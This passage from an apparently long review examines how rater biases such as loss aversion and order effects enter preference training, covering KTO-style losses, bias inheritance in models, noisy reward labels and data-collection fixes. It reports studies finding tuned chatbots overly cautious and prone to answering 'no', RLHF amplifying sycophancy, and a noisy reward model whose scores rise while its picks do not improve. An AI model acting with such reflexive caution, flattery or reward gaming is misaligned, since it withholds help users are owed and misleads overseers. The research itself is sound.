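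One change is to update the reference model during training. Every $k$ steps, it is given the weights that the model in training had just before its latest update. The reasoning is that people's standards change as a model improves, so the baseline should change too. This is closer to a moving reference point than anything in KTO, but the updates follow training steps rather than users' experience.

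The other change is to clip each token's probability ratio before it enters the loss. The limits need not be symmetric around 1, and the best range for following instructions was 0.22 to 4.48. This range is symmetric in logarithms (−1.5 to 1.5), the scale on which KTO and DPO measure reward. If the reference model gives a token a 10% chance, the loss treats the new model's probability as no lower than 2.2% and no higher than 44.8%. A token whose ratio falls outside these limits has no effect on the update.

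Liu and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how often a judge model chose the Llama model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with both changes | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

The changes closed almost the entire gap, and for GRPO, training ran more than six times faster than the online version. KTO's improvement depends on the length correction because its answers became shorter. Without the correction, its win rate rose only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online KTO. Most of the benefit came from updating the reference model, but clipping was necessary to match online training. Data quality also mattered. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method matched online DPO when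 a smaller Gemma model had written the training responses (67.5% against 66.5%), but not when a Llama model had (56.3%).

These are strong engineering results, but their link to perception is much weaker. Liu and colleagues derive a rule for discarding tokens at random from Tversky and Kahneman's probability curve, assuming the curve has the same shape for text as for money. The rule takes from the curve a parameter between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person distorts probabilities. They then generalise the rule and let its parameters grow without limit, which turns random discarding into clipping. At that point the rule no longer contains the human parameter, and performance determines the clipping range. Raters also don't see token probabilities, which is close to the reason KTO's designers gave for leaving the probability curve out.

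The method also works where no human judgment is involved. On mathematics problems with automatic checking, a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated new solutions 64 times less often than in online training and reached the same accuracy, 59.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because the model reasons in language, a human abstraction. A simpler explanation is that clipping and a recent baseline keep updates small and training stable. Liu and colleagues concede that prospect theory may not extend to generated text and that measuring how people perceive so many possible outputs is intractable.

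### Modelling a bias or counting it twice

Suppose a developer took the psychology literally and set $\lambda_U$ to 2.25 and $\lambda_D$ to 1. When several users label the same response, KTO's net push on it is upwards only if

$$p\,\lambda_D>(1-p)\,\lambda_U,$$

where $p$ is now the share of thumbs-up. With equal weights, a response needs more than 50% approval. With the loss-averse weights it needs more than 69%, so training would steer the model away from answers that most users liked but a sizeable minority didn't.

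A heavier weight on thumbs-down labels wouldn't describe loss-averse raters. If such raters exist, their loss aversion has already affected which button they pressed, and the weight would apply it a second time. In the earlier example of raters with two different reference points, loss aversion lowered a response's approval from 50% to 43%. Undoing this would take a weight of about 1.3 on the thumbs-up labels, the opposite of what the name Kahneman-Tversky Optimization suggests. This weight is within the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, but they chose the range for its benchmark scores. Another response, or another mix of reference points, would need a different weight.

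These losses therefore don't model rater bias, and they correct it only by luck. A model of the rater would relate the quality of a response to its label, given what the rater had seen and expected, so that training could infer the quality from the label. KTO and Humanline apply their value functions and probability limits after the label is given, to the model's own probabilities, and have no input for the circumstances in which a person gave it. Losses meant to discount biased labels, which a later section covers, need some way to identify them.

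## What do models take over from these judgments?

KTO and similar losses leave most biased labels in place, so a bias that many raters share could end up in the model. Language models show several human-like biases. They often favour inaction in moral dilemmas, and many change their answer when someone rewords a choice. But they show little loss aversion. None of the studies described here measured a bias in raters and then found it in a model trained on those raters' labels.

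A bias in a chatbot can come from at least three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it by people who have the bias or write about it. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to write the kind of answer that raters or AI judges prefer.

Suppose a chatbot tends to advise people against changing jobs. The pretraining text may have been full of cautious career advice, the example answers may have been cautious, or raters may have preferred cautious replies. The chatbot would behave the same way in all three cases, so to find the cause, researchers have to compare models that were trained differently.

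### Biases before and after tuning

Two studies led by Itay Itzhak make such comparisons, and their results seem at first to disagree. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested pretrained models and their tuned versions on three classic biases. One was the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure thing. A 20% chance of $4,000 is worth slightly more on average than a 25% chance of $3,000. If both chances are quadrupled, to 80% and 100%, the first option is still worth more on average, but many people switch to the second because it is now certain.

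The second was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. The third was the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more appealing. The bias score is the rate at which a model picks the relevant answer when the feature that triggers the bias is present, minus the rate when it is absent. A negative score means the model shows the opposite of the human pattern.

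| Bias | GPT-3, pretrained only | With instruction tuning | With human feedback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Attraction effect, cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Attraction effect, dearer product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

The jump from 0.24 to 0.67 is the clearest hint here that preference training strengthens a bias. However, these were commercial models, and OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback between versions. Belief bias also rose just as clearly in Flan-T5, which was tuned only on instructions, so a bias can grow without human feedback. None of these results demonstrates loss aversion. The certainty effect involves only gains, and prospect theory attributes it to how people distort probabilities.

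The zeros in the first column are also hard to interpret. A pretrained model that doesn't understand the question will answer both versions much the same way and score zero. The researchers also scored the pretrained models differently, using each model's most probable answer rather than the text it wrote.

In the follow-up, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped instruction data between models. They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They then scored every model on 32 biases, including loss aversion and status quo bias, the preference for things as they are. If instruction data determined the biases, models tuned on the same data should have had similar patterns of bias.

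Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how cleanly the models form groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a lot. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned were also more alike when they shared pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the result may reflect more than the pretraining text.

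The two studies are compatible, since pretraining could determine which biases a model is prone to and tuning could determine how strongly they appear. But tuning doesn't always add bias: it lowered OLMo's score for the certainty effect from zero to −0.13. The 2025 experiment provides little evidence about raters because it swapped example answers rather than preference labels.

### Inaction in moral dilemmas

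Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for it in people and in four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Some problems set self-interest against helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

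The models also leaned towards answering "no". When the researchers reversed a question so that "yes" should have become "no", the models' answers were inconsistent by 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 in people.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a further experiment to find the source of the biases. It compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Maximilian Maier, one of the experiment's researchers, blames the biases on efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

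This is the best evidence that tuning can make a model cautious, but it doesn't show that preference training was responsible, because the chatbot had gone through several kinds of tuning. The chatbots also don't seem to have simply copied the bias from people, who were much less biased. Centaur, which learned from people's actual choices, didn't pick it up. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that assistant training made models less like people in other tasks too. Raters may want a chatbot to give more cautious advice than they would follow themselves, or the company may have asked for it.

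Part of the leaning towards "no" may come from the wording and order of the answers rather than from caution. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, with 1.35 million queries in total. The questions varied in whether they asked the model to approve or oppose an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the answer printed last. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting the action.

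GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. It seemed almost unbiased in the ordinary test (−0.08) but leaned towards approval by 0.42 once neutral labels removed the effect of the words. The form of the answer can change a model's apparent verdict, as it can with raters.

This matters for the largest recent benchmark, *OMIT the Action*, by Lee, Song and colleagues (2026). In one of its 218 scenarios, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. One version asks whether you will have your friend kill it, and the other asks whether you will stop a friend who is about to. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer live in one case and die in the other, which the benchmark counts as omission bias. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Larger models in the same family had lower rates. For Llama 3.1, the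 rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion.

Doing nothing always means answering "no" in this benchmark, so a model that favours the word "no" would look just as biased. Lee and colleagues also selected scenarios likely to reveal the bias, and the average rate was about 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random sample of all their valid scenarios. A low rate doesn't guarantee consistency. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, recommended action in both versions of 23% of scenarios.

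### Little loss aversion over money

If preference training passed on strong loss aversion, tuned models should show it when they choose between gambles. Marks and Vollberg gave nine such models choices between sure sums and 50-50 gambles, with gains and losses of up to £12. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the human benchmarks of 1.96 and 2.25. In the two models they studied most closely, λ was 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5 nano. These figures are less unusual compared with the lower human average of 1.31, or with the experiments in which people showed no loss aversion over a few dollars.

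The models also rated how each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. When they rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the money and the advantage for gains disappeared. A Llama model that had only been pretrained also rated gains as more intense. This suggests that raters didn't create the pattern, although Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary.

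Other measurements mostly agree. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) finds high loss aversion in GPT-3.5 but little or none in GPT-4.1. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen3 models that reason before answering had a λ of about 1. However, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger and more advanced models answer more like people on preference tasks. Models may therefore lose some human biases and keep others as they improve.

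When a model does show loss aversion, text alone may explain it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offered GPT-4o coin tosses with a $6 prize and losses of different sizes. Its λ was 1.09 without further information. λ rose to 1.79 when the model was given the abstract of the meta-analysis that puts the human average at 1.96, even though the abstract treats loss aversion as a bias. With an abstract reporting almost no loss aversion, λ was 1.04. The effect was much smaller in Qwen 2.5, at 1.17 and 1.05.

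The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so some of this was due to the models following that instruction. Another of their experiments left out that instruction, and made-up results from loss-averse people also raised λ, by about as much with a sample of 43 people as with one of 10,583. Although these experiments put the text in the prompt rather than in the training data, they suggest that models could learn loss aversion from descriptions of it, so a loss-averse model wouldn't be good evidence of loss-averse raters.

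### Framing and order effects

Framing and order effects are easier to find, but they depend on the kind of model. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as someone maximising the average payoff would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Changing the order of the gambles or switching from gains to losses hardly affected their choices. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were sensitive to both changes, and more sensitive to the switch than people were. Neither kind of model chose much like people, and the highest correlation with human choices among the leading models was 0.42.

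Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest a reason for the split. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues conclude that mathematical training accounts for most of the difference and that other parts of training have a limited effect. If so, the amount of human feedback poorly predicts how strongly framing affects a model. However, the test used only three basic pairs of gambles, and it can't measure λ well because every outcome in the loss versions was a loss.

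Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on medical, legal, moral and personal dilemmas in *Framing Matters*. They rewrote each dilemma to stress different values, to stress short- or long-term consequences, or to make one option more vivid. On average, 28.6% of decisions changed. They also measured how often a plain paraphrase changed the decision, a baseline that most studies of raters lack.

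| What the rewording stressed | Decisions changed | Changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Time horizon | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Vividness | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Rewordings that stressed different values changed about twice as many decisions as paraphrases did, while vivid wording changed no more than paraphrases did. Some of the rewordings may also have altered the facts. One changed "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a reader could reasonably treat as a different post. None of the rewordings turned gains into losses, so the effect needn't involve a reference point.

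### More risk-averse, but not necessarily loss-averse

A small amount of alignment training can make a model much more cautious about money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines. The model most often described itself as risk-neutral before the training and as risk-averse 98% of the time afterwards. It also invested less of an imaginary sum, so it probably hadn't just learned to sound responsible. Instructions to be risk-loving didn't easily reverse the change.

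The examples came from an existing dataset, not from raters comparing the model's answers. The experiment therefore shows that what a model learns about safety can affect unrelated decisions, but it doesn't show that raters' own attitudes to risk can.

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff, even when every outcome is a gain. Loss aversion affects only outcomes below the reference point. A person with a λ of 2.25 and an exponent of 1 refuses an even chance of winning or losing $10, but has no preference between a sure $10 and an even chance of $20 or nothing. A person with a λ of 1 and an exponent of 0.88 is indifferent to the first bet but prefers the sure $10, which is worth 7.6 to him, to the chance of $20, which is worth 7.0.

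Ouyang and colleagues offered the model $10 and let it invest any part of the money in an asset that was equally likely to double the investment or lose all of it. Since the possible gain and loss were the same size, either risk aversion or loss aversion would lead to a small investment.

Other studies show that the two can separate in models. Loss aversion fell sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, but risk aversion didn't change significantly. In the experiment by Marks and Vollberg, most models usually took the sure sum when the gamble had the same average payoff, although their λ was close to 1. A chatbot's cautious financial advice is therefore not a sign that it has learned loss aversion. (Developers can also train models towards human attitudes to risk on purpose, which the section on correcting or preserving these effects discusses.)

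### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment appeared earlier, also tested how bad labels affect reward models. He swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs in a public dataset of human preferences, then trained reward models on the result. The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters. Halving it for Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters, required swapping 32.6% of labels.

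Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, barely showed the damage. With 10% of labels swapped, it fell by 0.9 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry model explains why. If a share $p$ of raters prefers A to B and a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels is swapped at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

When 80% of raters prefer A to B, the difference in their scores should be 1.39. Swapping 22% of the labels lowers A's share to 67% and roughly halves the difference, to about 0.7. A keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. With limited data, the smaller difference makes the model more likely to rank a pair wrongly, but most pairs keep their order.

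The damage shows up when a developer uses the reward model. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let each reward model pick the best, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels swapped picked no better than random. But its own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think its picks were steadily improving. Its scores also correlated more strongly with answer length (0.39, compared with 0.16 for the clean model). Noisy labels could therefore lead a chatbot to give longer answers even if raters didn't prefer length any more than before.

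A bias that raters share can reverse the preference a reward model learns, even when the same number of random label swaps would not. Suppose 55% of raters would prefer a bold answer to a cautious one. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowers the bold answer's share to 54%, so it still wins. If a shared leaning towards caution instead moves 10% of the labels from the bold answer to the cautious one, the bold answer's share falls to 45% and it loses. If the leaning recurs across prompts, the reward model learns to favour caution in general. Accuracy wouldn't reveal this if the test labels came from the same raters, because a reward model that had learned their bias would predict those labels better.

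Wu's result of 16% or 33% is therefore not a safe limit for biased labels. In another of his tests, which is slightly closer to real bias, swapping the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins flipped 40% of DeBERTa's preferences, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%). Swapping the 30% with the largest margins flipped 23%. Order and earlier items also influence people most when pairs are close. But reversing every close pair is much more extreme than anything raters are likely to do, and it still doesn't favour one kind of answer.

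### Which values could pass from raters to models?

Three values seem plausible candidates: caution about change, a preference for the familiar answer, and more weight on avoiding faults than on adding merit.

| Possible value | Is it present in models? | Does it come from raters? |
|---|---|---|
| Caution about change | Shown for inaction in moral dilemmas, though some tests confuse it with answering "no" | Suggested, because a chatbot had it and its pretrained version didn't |
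| Preference for the familiar answer | Untested | Untested |
| More weight on avoiding faults than on adding merit | Untested for the quality of advice; weak or absent for money | Untested |

Even the evidence for caution is limited, because a model that recommends inaction may not favor the status quo. Doing nothing often keeps things as they are, but in the second deer scenario it lets the friend go ahead. *CogBias* (2026) cites experiments in people that separated omission bias from status quo bias, which is the one economists have linked to loss aversion.

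The closest result on familiarity is about popularity. Yechiam and Tarabeih told models that two currencies had equal value but that people preferred one of them. When following that preference cost nothing, 37.5% of the simulated participants did so, taking a sure payment only if it was in the favoured currency. These participants deferred to other people's choices, whereas a rater who prefers a response because it resembles the last one would teach a model to keep writing in the style that raters already know.

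Loss-averse raters would be most likely to pass on the third value. A model that had learned it might leave out a useful but uncertain suggestion, or pad its advice with warnings. Gambles can't test for this, because a model could treat a lost pound and a gained pound equally and still treat a factual error as much worse than an equally large improvement. Such behaviour also wouldn't be clear evidence of raters' psychology, because they may be following guidelines to penalise errors heavily.

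To trace a model's bias to its raters, researchers would have to measure the bias in the raters, then compare models trained on their labels with models trained on less biased labels. The tweet experiment by Kern and colleagues comes closest, because the layout of the form affected both the labels and the models trained on them. But those models only labeled tweets, and nobody used them to train a chatbot. Wu also cites an analysis in which RLHF amplifies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, when the preference labels are biased.

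## How can data collection and training reduce these effects?

Developers can easily remove most of an order effect by showing responses in random order and recording which came first. A shifting reference point is harder to correct because it depends on the rater's expectations, and developers can record only what might have shaped them. It is therefore safest to reduce these effects during data collection, since correcting labels afterwards requires developers to assume which influences on a rater are mistakes.

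### Randomise, repeat and spread out

Randomizing which response appears on the left keeps position from favoring any model. It also lets researchers measure how much raters favor one side without collecting extra labels, because the left response should win half the time if position doesn't matter. With 10,000 labels, even a difference of two percentage points from 50% would stand out.

Each rater should also see the tasks in a separate random order. A fixed order left much of the bias in the translation scores that Mathur and colleagues analysed. With separate orders, each response follows good answers for some raters and bad answers for others. Loss-averse raters might still approve fewer responses overall, but they would approve a better response more often than a worse one, because they would judge both against the same mix of reference points.

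Annotators should see some pairs again later, half of them unchanged and half with the sides swapped. The unchanged pairs show how often annotators change their choice through ordinary inconsistency, and the order effect is measured by how much more often they do so when the sides are swapped. Even with 500 pairs of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 percentage points, so repeating pairs will reveal a large order effect but not a small one.

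Developers can also keep related items apart. For example, a platform could follow the carpet question with one about taxes instead of one about wine on a sofa. In Radbruch and Schiprowski's data, interviewers compared a candidate with the previous one most when the two were similar, and less after a longer break. Interviews are only indirect evidence about rating text, however, and raters may work more slowly if they have to change subject every time.

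### A shared set of examples before work begins

Raters who see different examples first start with different standards. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, tried giving everyone the same start. Online workers read customer reviews and scored how positive the writer was, from 1 to 5. Everyone scored 15 reviews, and some workers scored three extra reviews first. The researchers used as each review's correct score the average from at least 120 other people, who saw the reviews in random order.

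The table shows how far workers' scores were from that average, excluding the error they couldn't avoid because they had to give whole numbers.

| Reviews | No extra reviews | Three random reviews first | Three chosen reviews first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, first set | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Food, second set | 0.44 | not tested | 0.34 |
| Hotels | 0.21 | not tested | 0.16 |

Random reviews also helped, so practice alone accounts for about a third of the improvement on the first set, and the choice of reviews accounts for the rest. Most of the benefit came early. Over the first five reviews, the average error was 0.61 without the extra reviews and 0.46 with the chosen ones, about the level other workers reached by the end of the batch.

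Toker and colleagues used machine learning to find which openings led to low errors. Under their rules, the first review isn't extreme, the second is very negative, and the third is near the middle of the scale, with little disagreement about the last two. The rules are only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind them distinguished high-error sessions from low-error ones just 61% of the time. But they also worked for hotel reviews, even though they were derived from food reviews.

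Other groups of workers began with extreme reviews, and those who saw very positive ones first gave lower scores overall, while those who saw very negative ones first gave higher scores. This is a contrast effect, like the one in the search study, where a run of good pages lowered the labels given to later ones. It suggests that the opening items set a reference point.

Giving all raters the same opening examples makes their judgments more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. Toker and colleagues measured error against the average of a crowd, so their method can't correct a bias that the whole crowd shares. It could even create one if the opening examples are too good, because every rater would begin with the same high standard and adding raters wouldn't average that out. A developer could guard against this by preparing several sets of examples, assigning them at random and checking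 whether the later labels differ between sets.

### Teaching raters to answer as the formula assumes

A developer can keep the existing formula for raters' preferences and try to get raters to follow it more closely. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. People said which of two short routes they preferred.

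There are at least two sensible ways to compare them. A person can add up the points within each route, which favours a detour to pick up a coin. Or they can ask which route shows better decisions, which favours heading straight for the goal, even if the vehicle hasn't arrived yet. An algorithm that assumes people do one of these will misread people who do the other. The researchers tried to move people towards each method in turn:

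| What the researchers changed | Did people add up points more? | Did people judge decisions more? |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant figure beside each route | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | Slightly | Too little to rule out chance |

The experiments that showed the figures had about 40 people in each group, but the other experiments had only nine or ten. The researchers suspect that training people to judge decisions didn't carry over to a new game because the training tired them out.

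Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider the points a route had earned and where it left the vehicle. The question instead significantly shifted people towards judging the decisions.

People trained to add up points gave answers that fitted that formula more closely, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from their answers than from untrained people's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the formula.

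The main objection to this kind of training is that it shapes the preferences it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express a preference, not what they value. That is plausible in the game, because the researchers told participants what a coin and the goal were worth. Raters judging an answer about a carpet aren't told how much its warmth is worth. If they construct their preferences while answering, changing the question may also change what they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves say that judgments in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences, which supports the objection.

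How serious the problem is depends on what raters learn. Instructions to read both responses before choosing, or not to mark an answer down because the last one was brilliant, tell raters to set aside influences that few people would defend. Telling them that accuracy counts twice as much as warmth, however, sets a policy. A company may have good reasons for that policy, but it can't then cite the labels as evidence that people prefer accuracy.

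### Recording what the rater saw

If a platform records the position of each response and what came before it, the developer can estimate those influences along with the reward. For preference labels, the Bradley-Terry formula needs the order term $d$ from earlier and a new term for the previous response:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B+d\,s+c\,x\big).$$

Here $s$ is 1 if A is in the favoured position and −1 if B is, and $x$ describes the previous response. The fitting procedure estimates $d$ and $c$ from the labels. When the reward model scores new responses, the developer sets $s$ and $x$ to zero, so only $r$ remains.

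Cai and colleagues tested the position term on AI judges. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 models, with every pair judged in both orders, then built lopsided datasets in which only 5% of the pairs appeared in the less common order. On these datasets, a method that ignored order became much worse at predicting people's votes, while the version with a position term stayed accurate. They didn't include a position term for the human votes, so the experiment doesn't test whether the correction works on human raters.

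The previous response is harder to include, but for approvals the developer can add its quality to the formula. Suppose the chance of approval is $\sigma(r-c\,m)$, where $m$ is how much better the previous response was than average and $c\,m$ is how much it raises the rater's standard. A higher standard then lowers the chance of approval, and setting $m$ to zero gives the approval rate after an average response.

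The same term has no effect when raters compare a pair. If an excellent previous response lowers the value of both candidates by $c\,m$, the shift cancels, as a shared reference point did earlier for raters without loss aversion, and the labels contain no information about $c$. A previous response can change a choice only if it affects A and B differently, so the term has to involve their attributes. In the formula above, $x$ could be 1 if the previous response resembled A and −1 if it resembled B.

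The earlier example of an accurate response A and a warm response B shows how this helps. The two were equally good, but the ordinary formula gave A a lead of 0.71 because most comparisons followed a response like A. In log odds, A's win rate was 2.5 after a response like A and −2.5 after one like B. The extended formula therefore has to satisfy

$$r_A-r_B+c=2.5,\qquad r_A-r_B-c=-2.5,$$

which gives $c=2.5$ and $r_A-r_B=0$. The false lead disappears.

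With real data, someone has to measure how accurate and warm each response is, and errors in those measurements would leave part of the bias in the reward. Detecting small effects also takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point change in a win rate near 50%, a developer needs roughly 4,300 labels for each kind of previous response.

The correction can do harm if the previous response isn't random, as in a chat, where bad answers tend to come in runs. Approval would be low after a bad answer because the next answer was often bad too, but the fitting procedure would attribute this to the rater's mood and raise the scores of answers that deserved their thumbs-down. Randomly ordering the tasks avoids this problem, so randomising and correcting work best together.

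The developer also has to decide what counts as neutral. Setting position to zero is uncontroversial, because appearing on the left doesn't make a response better. But the approval rate "after an average response" depends on which responses are averaged, and last year's average chatbot answer would be a low standard today.

### Giving less weight to suspicious labels

Developers often have old datasets with no record of what raters saw. Horter and colleagues propose having an AI judge look for signs of bias in the labels themselves. The judge estimates $D$, the chance that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and the label gets the weight

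$$w=\sigma\big(k\,(t-D)\big).$$

The threshold $t$ is the value of $D$ at which the weight is one half, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls near $t$. With $k=10$ and $t=0.5$, a label with $D=0.2$ has a weight of about 0.95, and one with $D=0.8$ has a weight of about 0.05. The weight multiplies the difference in reward inside the training loss, $-\log\sigma\big(w\,(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$, so a label with a low weight has little influence on the reward model. KTO also gives some labels less weight, but it doesn't estimate whether the rater was biased.

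Suppose three of four raters choose a tempting wrong answer over the correct one. With equal weights, the Bradley-Terry model gives the wrong answer a lead of 1.1. If the judge gives those three labels a $D$ of 0.8 and the fourth a $D$ of 0.2, the correct answer leads by about 2.6, so one careful rater can outweigh three biased ones.

Horter and colleagues tested this on CogBias, a dataset of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger about 30 biases. For each question, they paired the least biased answer with the most biased one and simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these raters' labels. Before training, the model chose the least biased answer 42.4% of the time.

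| Biased labels for each correct one | Least biased answer chosen, equal weights | Least biased answer chosen, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Lowering all the weights equally, to 0.1 or 0.5, made no difference, because the biased labels were still in the majority. The judge also had to consider the rater's choice. On a smaller dataset, weights based only on whether the question invited bias gave 9.4% correct answers, while weights based on the chosen response gave 54.6%. A label from a rater who avoids the bias on such a question is particularly useful, but weighting by the question alone discounts it.

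The method's success depends almost entirely on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with equal weights. For the four that it recognised no better than chance, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also tested the judge on 20 examples of each bias with known answers, and reversed its scores for the kinds it systematically got wrong.

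These questions had a best answer, so choosing the other one was itself a sign of bias, whereas preferring a warm answer to an accurate one is not. The judge's input includes the prompt, the two responses and the label, but not what the rater had just read, so it can't detect a shifted reference point. A platform that recorded the rater's previous tasks could give them to the judge, but it could also use them directly in the correction described above.

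The weight also always lies between 0 and 1, so it can reduce or remove a label's influence but can't reverse the label. If all four raters had chosen the tempting answer, training would still favour that answer, but more slowly. A different formula could treat $D$ as the chance that the label is wrong and count it as evidence for the other response, but a high chance of bias doesn't mean a high chance of a wrong label, because a biased rater may have chosen the same response they would have chosen without the bias.

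### Learning the bias from behaviour

All these corrections require a developer to know roughly what the bias looks like. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether an algorithm could learn it instead. They simulated people, some short-sighted and some over- or underconfident, moving around a grid towards rewards. A neural network learned how these people planned, and a second step inferred which rewards they wanted. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

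Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. On average, the planner collected 67% of the reward when the algorithm assumed perfect planning and 80% when it assumed planning with random errors. It collected about 86% when the algorithm learned the bias, and 90% when the algorithm also knew the true goals in some of the grids. But the neural network was imprecise. For simulated people with no bias, it recovered 87% of the reward, while an exact model of how they planned recovered 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from this imprecision outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

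The algorithm also needed to start by assuming that people plan nearly perfectly, and then adjust. Without that assumption, the planner collected about 3% of the reward.

Such an assumption is necessary because behaviour alone can't separate a goal from the method of pursuing it, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Their proof starts with a method that ignores the goal and always produces the observed behaviour. This method fits every goal, so observation can't rule any of them out.

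Preferring simple explanations makes the problem worse because it favours the wrong ones. Suppose a rater tends to choose the response most like the last one they saw. One explanation is that they have no goal and just behave this way. Another is that they want exactly what they chose each time, including the similarity. Both are barely more complicated than a description of the behaviour. Most people would find it more reasonable to say that the rater wants good answers and familiarity distracts them, but that explanation is longer because it has to specify which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions", which nobody can derive from observation.

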